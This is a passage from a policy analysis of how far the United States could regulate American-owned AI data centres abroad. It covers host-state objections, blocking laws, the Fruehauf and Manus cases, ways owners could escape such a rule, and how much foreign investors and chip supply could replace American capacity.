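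The regulator could also avoid the IRS's matching problem by giving each large site a registration number. If the number appeared on chip orders, loan agreements and owners' reports, a missing report would be easy to spot. For example, if the American bank's loan papers named the American firm but the firm had reported nothing, an official could discover the omission just by comparing two files.

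A hidden agreement would be the hardest violation to detect. The American firm could sell its shares to a friendly company in C and keep a secret right to buy them back for a dollar. The site's register, lenders and chip supplier would all have accurate records of the new legal owner but no record of the agreement. Investigators would have to notice that the price was suspiciously low or hear about the deal from an insider. American law already offers informants 10% to 30% of large penalties for sanctions violations. At 10%, the reward on a $1.2 billion fine would be $120 million. The 1800 slave-trade act also paid informants a share of the penalties.

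## When the country hosting the data centre objects

Host state B may respond to an American order about the example project with an order of its own. If Congress requires the American firm to report on the chips, B may declare the site's records a state secret. If Congress orders a sale, B may refuse to approve any buyer. If Congress wants the chips switched off, B may order the operating company to keep them running, or put somebody else in charge of the company. International law allows both states to make law for the site and does not clearly rank their claims. In the two best-known cases, the host state's courts enforced its wishes.

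### Fruehauf's trailers for China

At the end of 1964 the French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers from Fruehauf-France to export to China. Americans owned most of Fruehauf-France, and at the time the United States banned nearly all trade with China, including trade by foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled. After the Treasury Department intervened, the American parent told Fruehauf-France to cancel the contract.

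Fruehauf-France's president, Raoul Massardy, asked Berliet to release the company from the contract, but Berliet refused and threatened to sue. According to Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a case summary for law students, Berliet accounted for 40% of Fruehauf-France's exports, cancellation could have cost more than five million francs in damages, and the company's collapse would have put more than 600 French employees out of work. Massardy resigned, and he and the other French directors, a minority on the board, went to court.

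A commercial court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and fulfil the contract. The American directors appealed, arguing that judges had no right to overrule the majority. In May 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment because the company's interests came before those of particular shareholders, even a majority. The judges could rely on French company law without deciding whether the American embargo was valid. The Treasury Department then dropped the matter, reasoning that the Americans no longer controlled the company.

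The case is awkward for the home state because Washington had pressured the American parent. Corcoran notes in *The Trading with the Enemy Act*, a study of the embargo's effects in Canada, that the government had apparently never acted directly against a foreign subsidiary, preferring to pursue its American shareholders. A duty on the parent is easier to defend legally, but in this case pressure on the parent did not stop the trailers from being delivered.

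### The Soviet gas pipeline

In December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, President Reagan restricted American exports for a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the restrictions to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies using American technology under licence, even if they had already signed contracts. European governments wanted the pipeline. Britain, West Germany and Italy ordered their companies to go ahead, according to the August 1982 newspaper report *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*.

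France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver the compressors it had promised. *Dresser Industries* (Appleton 1984) describes what followed. On 26 August the company shipped three of its 21 compressors. Two hours after the ship sailed, the Commerce Department asked for an order cutting Dresser France off from American exports, and got it the same day. Twelve days later officials narrowed the order to oil and gas equipment. By October they had imposed similar penalties on Italian, Scottish and German firms.

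Meanwhile, a dispute over a smaller order reached a Dutch court. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with a Texan parent, had agreed to supply a French buyer with 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground. Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V* notes that the delivery terms named the Soviet Union. Sensor refused to deliver because of the American rules, and the buyer sued.

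In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the District Court at The Hague considered three possible grounds for American jurisdiction:

- *Nationality.* Sensor was Dutch because it was formed under Dutch law. A 1956 treaty between the two countries also assigned companies to the state where they were formed.
- *Protection of the state.* This covered threats to a state's security or creditworthiness, but not its general foreign policy.
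- *Effects.* The sale of geophones to the Soviet Union would have no direct effect inside the United States.

The court ordered Sensor to deliver by 18 October or pay 10,000 guilders a day. The decision did not bind American courts, and it concerned an embargo that applied to the subsidiary. It would not have prevented the United States from ordering the Texan parent to sell Sensor.

Reagan lifted the pipeline restrictions on 13 November 1982. In his radio address (Reagan Library, 1982), he said the allies had agreed to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, and to tighten controls on strategic exports. France denied being a party to the agreement. According to a transcript at the Reagan Library, reporters asked Reagan whether he had caved in, and one told him that the Europeans "gave up pretty much nothing". Reagan disagreed. But existing contracts could go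 ahead, and Appleton judges the sanctions an "overwhelming failure". The American courts never decided whether the government had jurisdiction over Dresser France, because the case became moot.

### The host's case and the home state's case

The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the European Union, had sent Washington a detailed legal protest that August. The Community argued that every state may organise its own economy, and that the American rules forced European companies to carry out American policy in Europe. It said that companies formed in Europe were not American, that goods and technology had no nationality, and that the rules upset contracts companies had signed in good faith. It also pointed out that the United States had its own law against American companies joining other countries' boycotts, so it was imposing on Europeans what it would not accept at home.

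B could say much the same about the example project. It approved the site and connected it to the grid, and its hospitals and banks may rely on the chips. Its citizens would suffer from a shutdown ordered by a legislature they didn't elect.

Small (1988), in *Managing Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Problems*, gives the home state's case. He had handled these disputes as a State Department lawyer, and he argued that money laundering, securities fraud and the spread of military technology cross borders, so a government whose laws stop at its own border can't control them. In a dispute over transatlantic air fares, Britain had proposed that one country's law should apply to trade between two countries only as far as both agreed. Small thought this only looked fair, because the looser British rules would apply automatically whenever the two disagreed.

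Likewise, if every host had a veto, an American developer could choose the country with the weakest rules and train AI models there that American law prohibited. Small also pointed out that European states themselves applied their laws abroad. Sweden and Denmark, for example, required their companies to keep foreign subsidiaries from investing in South Africa.

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The European Community accepted that a state may regulate its own nationals abroad, even if this causes some overlap. Its protest is therefore a good argument against an order to the operating company, but a weak one against an order to the American firm. Small's argument is strongest if a training run in B could endanger people elsewhere, because B can't consent on their behalf. It gives little support to a ban meant only to bring construction jobs back to Ohio.

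### Blocking laws

A host can also prepare for such conflicts with a blocking law. The EU adopted its Blocking Statute in 1996 in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. The statute has an annex of foreign laws, and for each of them:

1. Companies must tell the European Commission within 30 days if the law affects their interests.
2. They may not obey it unless the Commission gives permission, which requires serious damage to their interests or the EU's.
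3. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on it.
4. Anyone whom its application harms can sue for damages in Europe.

The EU's blocking statute would not cover an American law on foreign compute until the Commission added that law to the statute's annex. In 2018, adding the renewed American sanctions on Iran took about three months. If the example project were in the Netherlands, the statute would then bind the Dutch operating company but generally not its American parent.

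The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021). Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with the Iranian bank's German branch in 2018, soon after the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list. The judges held that the EU's blocking statute applied even though no American official had ordered Telekom to end the contracts. A company may normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions, it has to prove otherwise. A court can then cancel the termination, though it must first weigh the losses the company would suffer.

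That exception may help the companies most tempted to comply with US demands. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, while Bank Melli paid Telekom roughly €2,000 a month.

Canada's Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act of 1985 lets the Attorney General forbid people in Canada to comply with a foreign measure. A 1992 order, amended in 1996, forbids compliance with the American embargo on Cuba, and a company that violates the order risks a fine of C$1.5 million. Canada has also used the act for a single building, a ferry terminal that Alaska leased in Prince Rupert, British Columbia. Alaska planned to rebuild the terminal under American funding rules that required American steel. In January 2015 Canada forbade compliance with those rules, and Alaska cancelled the project.

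China has had blocking rules since January 2021 but issued no order under them until 2 May 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). The order forbids anyone in China to implement American sanctions on five Chinese oil refineries. In April the government had also published broader rules. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) reports that these let officials carry out surprise inspections and list foreigners who promote improper measures. The South China Morning Post reports that the European Chamber of Commerce in China criticised the rules' "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion".

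Within weeks, Chinese officials used the April rules to stop people in China from helping an EU subsidy investigation. A companion regulation restricts unlawful information-gathering on Chinese supply chains. If B copied these rules, even an American reporting requirement could cause conflict, because the firm might break B's law by collecting the required information.

### Which state companies obey

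Large companies have mostly obeyed the United States. The French oil company Total had a contract to develop an Iranian gas field when the United States reimposed its sanctions in 2018. American banks took part in more than 90% of Total's financing, and the company had more than $10 billion of assets in the United States, but it had spent less than €40 million on the Iranian project. Total asked Washington for a waiver, did not get one and withdrew from the project. EU exports to Iran fell from about €10.8 billion in 2017 to €4.5 billion in 2019, although Iran's recession was also a cause.

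The fines under European blocking laws are too small to change this. In Germany, the maximum is €500,000.

Blocking laws have worked better when a company's business was mainly local. In 1997 Wal-Mart's Canadian subsidiary removed Cuban-made pyjamas from its shelves, then put them back after the Canadian government began to investigate. In 2007 the Austrian bank BAWAG closed its Cuban customers' accounts because an American fund was buying it. Austria opened proceedings under the blocking law, which gave the United States a reason to grant an exemption, and the bank restored the accounts.

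The American firm in the example project would therefore probably obey Congress, and the operating company would probably obey B, where its managers and machines are. The bank's position depends on whether it has a subsidiary in B. In early 2026 a Chinese company, Haiyue, sued the Chinese subsidiaries of two American banks for about $40 million after the banks blocked its payments under American sanctions. Courts in Beijing and Shanghai accepted the cases. The operating company might similarly sue the bank's subsidiary in B over a cancelled loan.

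### Investment treaties and trade law

Under an investment treaty, a state promises to treat investors from another state fairly and to compensate them if it takes their property. Investors can usually bring claims before international arbitrators. If B seized the example project, the American firm could use any investment treaty between the United States and B, but the United States has none with Brazil or Malaysia, for example. The holding company might instead use a treaty between C and B. In *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), arbitrators agreed to hear a Lithuanian company's claim although Ukrainians owned 99% of it. Some newer treaties exclude companies that foreigners control and that do no real business in their home state.

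B could owe compensation even without formally seizing the shares. After the Iranian revolution, Iran appointed a manager for an engineering firm that was half American-owned, and the American partner lost all influence. In 1984 the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal treated this as a taking and awarded the partner about $5.6 million. An administrator who left after a few months, as in the Fruehauf case, would be harder to challenge. B could also argue that the stake had lost most of its value before the takeover, because Congress had already ordered the American firm to shut the site down.

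None of this helps the American firm against the United States, because investment treaties protect only foreign investors. B's sovereign fund could not claim against the United States for its losses either, because its investment is in B.

Trade law is about as limited, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on services mainly cover how a state treats foreign suppliers. B would struggle to use them against an order requiring an American shareholder to sell. It would have a better case if Congress restricted American customers' use of computers in B, as the model clause does, because the United States has promised to keep its market open to foreign computer services. Antigua won a similar case in 2005 over American limits on online gambling. Arbitrators let it retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States did not open its market.

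The United States would probably invoke the national security exception, which it says no panel may review. A WTO panel read the exception more narrowly in 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine. But the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

### A government as co-owner

B's sovereign fund would be in a stronger position than Massardy, because it owns 40% of the operating company and belongs to the state that makes the law. If the American firm tried to shut the site down, the fund could ask B's courts to appoint an administrator. It could also secure a clause in the shareholders' agreement in advance that gives it the firm's votes whenever foreign law prevents the firm from acting in the operating company's interest.

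However, a host that takes over a company may still depend on the owner's home state. In October 2025 a Dutch court suspended the chief executive of Nexperia, a Dutch chip maker, and put nearly all the voting rights of its Chinese owner, Wingtech, under an administrator. Three days earlier, China had stopped Nexperia's Chinese business from exporting certain parts, which worried European carmakers. The administrator could not lift that export ban, and Wingtech has since sued in China for about $1.2 billion. Similarly, B's administrator could run the 50,000 chips but could not make the United States license replacements.

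European governments worry about this dependence, and American cloud companies have tried to reassure them. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to fight in court any order to suspend its European cloud services, and to keep copies of its code in Switzerland so that partners could continue the services if it lost. Amazon has set up a separate European cloud under a German company whose managers are EU citizens. These managers would have to obey European law if the US government told Amazon to cut off its customers, but Amazon still owns the company, so an American ownership rule would cover it.

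A European government that wants its own computing industry would resist an American order to switch the machines off. It might not object to an order to sell them, since it could benefit if the price was low and the new owner was European.

### Ways to reduce the conflict

A home state can waive its rule for companies abroad. In December 1969 the United States gave foreign subsidiaries a general licence to trade with China, without giving up its claim to control them. Corcoran found the licence narrower than it looked, because it excluded goods of American origin and set no minimum American content for that exclusion. Canadian newsprint made with American chemicals might still have needed permission. Similarly, a compute waiver that excluded sites with American chips would exempt hardly any sites.

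The home state can also consult the host before it acts. In 1957 the United States stopped Ford's Canadian subsidiary from selling 1,000 trucks to China, and in 1958 the two governments agreed to discuss such cases in future. Consultation suits an order to divest, which can wait a month, but is too slow to stop a forbidden training run that takes six days.

When an owner can't obey both states' laws, its home state can excuse it from the home law. The Swedish government said in 1985 that parent companies should make their subsidiaries follow its ban on investing in South Africa, but that Sweden should not force companies to break the law of the country they were in. An owner might abuse this excuse by asking the host state for an order that conflicts with the home law. American officials accused Dresser of doing so in 1982. A statute could therefore deny the excuse to anyone who requested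 the host's order.

| American order | B's likely objection | How to reduce the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Report the chips and owners | The information is secret | Let B's government collect the report and pass it on, as under most FATCA agreements |
| Sell the stake | B has not approved the buyer | Extend the deadline while B decides |
| Prevent forbidden training | B's law allows it | Agree on common limits |
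| Shut the site down | Local customers and contracts would suffer | Consult first, and excuse the firm if B takes control |

Recognising equivalent rules, as the model clause does, prevents many conflicts. WTO rules on services permit this, but other countries must have a fair chance to show that their rules are equivalent too.

In the most ambitious arrangement, states agree on common rules and each applies them to its own nationals. The draft AI treaty would need clearer wording to create such a system. Unilateral rules can develop into one, as they did for bribery. From 1977 the United States punished its companies for bribing foreign officials, and the companies complained that foreign competitors could still pay bribes. A 1997 convention committed other wealthy countries to similar laws. Under the convention, states that prosecute their nationals for crimes abroad must also prosecute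 them for bribing foreign officials, and if several states could bring the same case, they consult about which should.

Common rules still depend on each government's willingness to enforce them. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. According to Small, this cooperation made conflicts over jurisdiction less likely. But CoCom needed unanimity, could not punish anyone and left enforcement to its members. In the 1980s, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers, despite the controls Japan had agreed to.

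## How owners could leave the rule's reach, and who would replace them

An American ownership rule can only affect the foreign computing that Americans own, and nobody has measured that share well. The closest estimate, by Richardson and colleagues, covers 775 foreign data centre projects with about $360 billion of existing and planned investment. American companies operated 48% of these projects by investment, and 56% of those with AI uses.

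The study classifies each site by its operator's nationality, not its owner's. A Saudi-owned site run by an American company therefore counts as American, while a site owned by an American pension fund but run by a French company does not. The study also uses investment to estimate computing capacity, which is imprecise because building costs differ between countries. No operator was identified for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the investment. The American share of investment would be 48% if none of those operators were American and 84% if all of them were.

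The sample may also overrepresent government-backed projects relative to ordinary commercial ones, because the researchers built it in 2024 by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects" and then checking the results by hand.

Newer figures come closer to measuring ownership. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to the research group Epoch AI. But Epoch AI doesn't track which countries the chips are in, and it credits some jointly owned machines entirely to the technology company.

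It is still possible to estimate a rough minimum for the five companies' share of foreign capacity. About 55% of the capacity of the biggest cloud and internet companies was in the United States in late 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*. If AI chips were spread the same way, and the five companies owned every chip in the United States, they would still have 16 of the 45 percentage points abroad, or 36% of foreign capacity. But AI chips may well be more concentrated in the United States than other computing. If 71% of them were there, all of the five companies' chips could be in the United States, and the minimum would fall to zero. The 48% figure can therefore serve as a starting point but not as a measurement.

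### Giving up citizenship

A person can escape the rule by giving up citizenship. The United States allows this but imposes an exit tax on citizens with a net worth of at least $2 million, among others. They owe tax as if they had sold everything they own the day before they gave up citizenship. In 2025 the first $890,000 of gain was exempt.

An exit tax is a weak deterrent when the property loses value as quickly as AI chips do. Suppose an American bought a stake in the example project for $60 million and it is now worth $100 million. She would owe roughly $9 million in exit tax on about $39 million of gain. If the chips had aged and the stake had fallen to $50 million, she would owe nothing on it.

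The government can pursue people who underpay the exit tax. Roger Ver, an early bitcoin investor, renounced his citizenship in 2014. Prosecutors charged him ten years later with hiding much of his bitcoin to avoid the tax, and in October 2025 he agreed to pay about $50 million.

But the exit tax doesn't limit what a former citizen can own. Once she is a foreigner living abroad, the nationality principle no longer covers what she buys there. Congress could require her to sell her stake before she renounced, and fine her if she didn't. That would be easier to defend than refusing to let her renounce, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights protects the right to change nationality. Congress could also bar her from returning. A 1996 law already bars people who renounced to avoid tax, though officials have hardly ever applied it.

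### Moving the company

If the rule covers every company formed under American law, a company would need a new foreign parent to escape it. Moving its managers to Dublin would not be enough. Adding a foreign parent in this way is called an inversion. In the simplest version, shareholders exchange their shares for shares in a new Irish company, which then owns the American one, while the business and its owners stay the same.

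Congress removed most of the tax advantage in 2004. The tax treatment now depends on how much of the new parent the old shareholders receive for their old shares. The table assumes an American company worth $20 billion that merges with a foreign company entirely by exchanging shares.

| Old shareholders' part of the new parent | Tax treatment | Value of the foreign company |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | The parent counts as American | Up to $5 billion |
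| At least 60% but less than 80% | The parent is foreign, but the group loses some tax benefits for ten years | More than $5 billion, up to $13.3 billion |
| Less than 60% | The parent is foreign | More than $13.3 billion |

There is an exception for groups that have at least a quarter of their staff, assets and income in the new parent's country.

The biggest data centre owners would struggle to find a large enough foreign company to merge with. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump Threatens a “Tremendous Tax” on Companies That Build Data Centers Overseas*, puts Alphabet's value at $3.35 trillion. For its shareholders to own less than 80% of the merged company, Alphabet would need a partner worth more than about $840 billion, and very few foreign companies are that large. A smaller company that rents out AI chips could find a partner more easily.

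The Treasury Department can also make the ownership calculation stricter. In 2015 the drug maker Pfizer agreed to a $160 billion merger with Allergan, an Irish-registered company, that would have left Pfizer's shareholders with 56% of the new parent. In April 2016 the department issued rules that excluded shares Allergan had recently used to buy American companies, so the Pfizer shareholders' stake would have been calculated as more than 60%. The companies called off the merger within two days.

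These rules apply only to tax. Under Part 850, the Irish parent of an inverted company would not be a U.S. person if its managers had left the country too. A compute rule would need its own version of the 80% test. Even that would miss founders who formed their first company in the Cayman Islands, because they would have no American company to move. The rule could cover them only as individuals, and only if they were American.

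### Smaller stakes and rented machines

An owner can also reduce its stake below the threshold for ownership or control. An owner that really gives up both the shares and the influence has obeyed the rule. If the owner keeps an option to buy the shares back, a statute can count the option as shares.

Renting is a much bigger way out of the rule, because leading AI companies already do it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own most of the computing they use, according to Epoch AI. In Queensland, the developer Zerra DC has proposed a data centre with Anthropic as its long-term main tenant. Information Age's *Australian data centre builds face Trump tax threat* notes that President Trump did not say whether his tax would cover sites that American companies only lease. According to Ehsan, Trump also did not say whether it would cover foreign subsidiaries or existing sites.

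A rule that covered only owners would apply to American landlords such as Equinix and Digital Realty but not to the American tenants of foreign landlords. The model clause avoids this by also limiting rented chip-hours.

A developer could respond by licensing its finished model to a foreign company that runs the model on the company's own machines. The developer could then serve foreign customers even under a strict ownership rule, because it would neither own nor rent the computers. Licensing would not help it carry out a forbidden training run, because the model must be trained before it can be licensed.

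### Manus and the limits of moving

Manus, a company that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), started in Wuhan and Beijing and tried to leave China in 2025. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a briefing by the law firm O'Melveny, reports that Manus closed its Chinese operations that summer and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. Meta bought the company for $2 billion in December.

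Chinese officials began examining the deal soon afterwards. In March 2026 they barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the acquisition. Its one-line statement did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

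China's order to undo the Manus sale came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks under rules in force since 2021. It was the first time China had used these rules to reverse a completed deal. O'Melveny points out that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, so the Singapore registration was no defence. Officials had also considered export controls and data rules, but neither would have let them undo a sale.

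Meta had already merged Manus into its operations, and undoing that took months. In June, early investors planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). In September, Manus announced that it was independent again. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* reports that in October Manus raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and existing investors including Tencent. Press reports had valued it at $4 billion, twice what Meta paid.

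Beijing therefore removed the American owner but has not so far brought the company back to China. Manus was still in Singapore in October, and its two founders had appeared at a product launch there in September.

The order gave no reasons, so it is hard to know how much each kind of pressure mattered. Keeping two founders in the country was probably effective, and Meta earns billions of dollars from Chinese advertisers. A home state can use such pressure on people and companies that still need something from it, even when their business has changed nationality on paper. It would work less well on an investor whose family and money had all left the country.

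China also acted on a narrower legal basis than the result suggests. It reviewed a foreigner's purchase of a business it regarded as Chinese, and did not claim that every company with Chinese founders must follow Chinese law on what it owns abroad. An American rule that covered any foreign company with American origins would have a weak basis under the usual tests of nationality. A rule would be easier to defend if it applied for a fixed number of years to companies that were American when the law was announced.

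### Ships and satellites

An American owner would still be subject to American law if it moved its machines beyond every country's territory. On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the state that registers it, so if the American firm put its chips on a ship registered in Liberia, Liberia could regulate the ship. The United States could still regulate the owner, as it did in 1800 with Americans who held shares in slave ships. A fixed platform within 200 nautical miles of a coast is normally under the coastal state's jurisdiction.

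Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it in orbit. The treaty also requires states to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space, which gives the owner's home state a stronger role than it has over a data centre in Malaysia. American citizens and companies already need an American licence to launch a rocket from another country. But they could pay a foreign company to launch the chips, so a compute rule should cover the chips as well as the launch. Orbital computing is still small. The satellite that the American start-up Starcloud launched in November 2025 carried a single H100.

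### How replacement changes the result

Even if no American owner escaped the rule, foreigners could take over the sites or build their own. If the home state's nationals hold a share *s* of foreign capacity, the rule removes all their holdings, and other investors replace a fraction *q* of them, total foreign capacity falls by a fraction *s*(1 − *q*).

With *s* = 0.48 and *q* = 0.5, the fall is 0.48 × 0.5, or 24%. This figure is an illustration, because the value of *s* describes operators and nobody has measured *q*. The table shows how much the result changes with other values. Its bottom row uses the American share of investment among projects with a known operator.

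| American share (*s*) | No replacement | Half replaced | 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48%, all projects | 48% | 24% | 4.8% |
| 56%, AI projects | 56% | 28% | 5.6% |
| 75%, known operators only | 75% | 37.5% | 7.5% |

Owners who leave the rule's reach reduce its effect further. If they kept a quarter of the American-held capacity, the 24% would fall to 18%.

New owners could almost fully replace the old ones at data centres that already exist. A buyer would take over a working site, much as South African companies took over the businesses of departing American firms, and the chips might keep running without interruption. For sites not yet built, a new owner would have to find the money, the skilled staff and the chips. An ownership rule would therefore mostly slow the building of new data centres.

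Fast growth could also hide the effect. The capacity of the largest cloud and internet companies grew by 36% worldwide in a year, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). At that rate, foreign capacity would recover from a 24% fall within a year, though growth would probably be slower without American companies.

Foreign capacity could also fall without reducing the world's capacity, because American companies might install the same chips in Texas instead. That would satisfy a government that wants the industry at home, but not one that wants fewer chips in use.

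### How much the Gulf could replace

The Gulf states' investment funds are the most obvious replacements. State-owned investors around the world put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, according to The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026). Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi fund, supplied $12.9 billion of that, and the Kuwaiti and Qatari funds supplied a combined $10 billion more. The seven main Gulf funds invested $126 billion across all industries.

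48% of the $360 billion in Richardson and colleagues' sample is about $173 billion, so replacing half of that would cost about $86 billion. The Gulf funds could afford this over several years, especially if they borrowed. EnterpriseAM's *War or not, Gulf sovereign funds keep investing* puts their assets at around $5 trillion and reports that they invested almost $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, despite a war in the region.

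Matching the American companies' current spending would be much harder. Amazon alone expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Ehsan, although much of that is in the United States and some is unrelated to AI.

The funds also have other uses for their money. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets* reports that 59% of the deals by the seven most active Gulf funds in 2025 were in the United States. Some of that money supports the American companies that the funds would replace. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped finance Anthropic's expansion of its computing capacity, according to Fortune (2026). The funds could redirect such investments to buildings and chips, but they would give up stakes in the leading AI developers.

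Reactions to Trump's announcement of 20 November were mixed. In The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, David Bach, the president of a Swiss business school, called American unpredictability both a risk and "a tremendous opportunity" for the region. The head of Strataphy, a Saudi cooling company, said it would be "fantastic news" if the restrictions extended to its American competitors, though he did not expect that. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) treated the announcement as an added risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the Gulf.

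None of this is strong evidence about *q*. The article in The National names no fund that promised to replace an American investor, and a supplier that would gain from less competition has a reason to welcome it. The region's largest project, Stargate UAE, also shows how hard it would be to replace American companies altogether. The one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi involves OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, along with the local company G42 and SoftBank of Japan.

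A Gulf fund could buy out the American owners of such a site and hire the same American company to run it. The American share would then fall to zero when measured by ownership but stay the same in a study that counts operators.

### Chips as the limit on replacement

The new owners would still need chips, and most would have to buy them from American companies. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chip type they knew. According to its chief executive's estimate in The National, Nvidia receives about 40% of the big cloud companies' capital spending but about 80% of other AI infrastructure operators' spending. The new owners may therefore depend on Nvidia more than Google and Amazon do, since those two also design their own chips.

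Chip supply is limited, but an ownership rule would also free some chips for other buyers. How many it frees, and therefore *q*, depends partly on whether the departing owners use their chips elsewhere. If Google cancelled a site in Finland and did not use the chips at another site, Nvidia could sell more to a Saudi company. If Google installed them in Ohio instead, the Saudi company would wait for factories to make more.

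The value of *q* depends even more on American licences. Egan reports that in May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a plan for the Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That is enough for ten sites with as many chips as the example project, so *q* could be high if Washington approved similar deals elsewhere. If Washington refused licences to the new owners, *q* would be low for new sites.

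Some governments are already trying to depend less on American companies. The consultancy Deloitte predicts that companies from outside the United States and China will double their share of the world's AI computing from 10% to about 20% by 2030. Some of the capacity that other owners added after a ban on American ownership would therefore have been built anyway.

Chinese companies could also replace American owners, as Trump warned. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up only 5% of the investment in Richardson and colleagues' sample, and almost none of the investment in AI projects, although information on Chinese projects is poor. But a host state that had lost its American investors and could not get American chips would have more reason to invite Chinese companies in.
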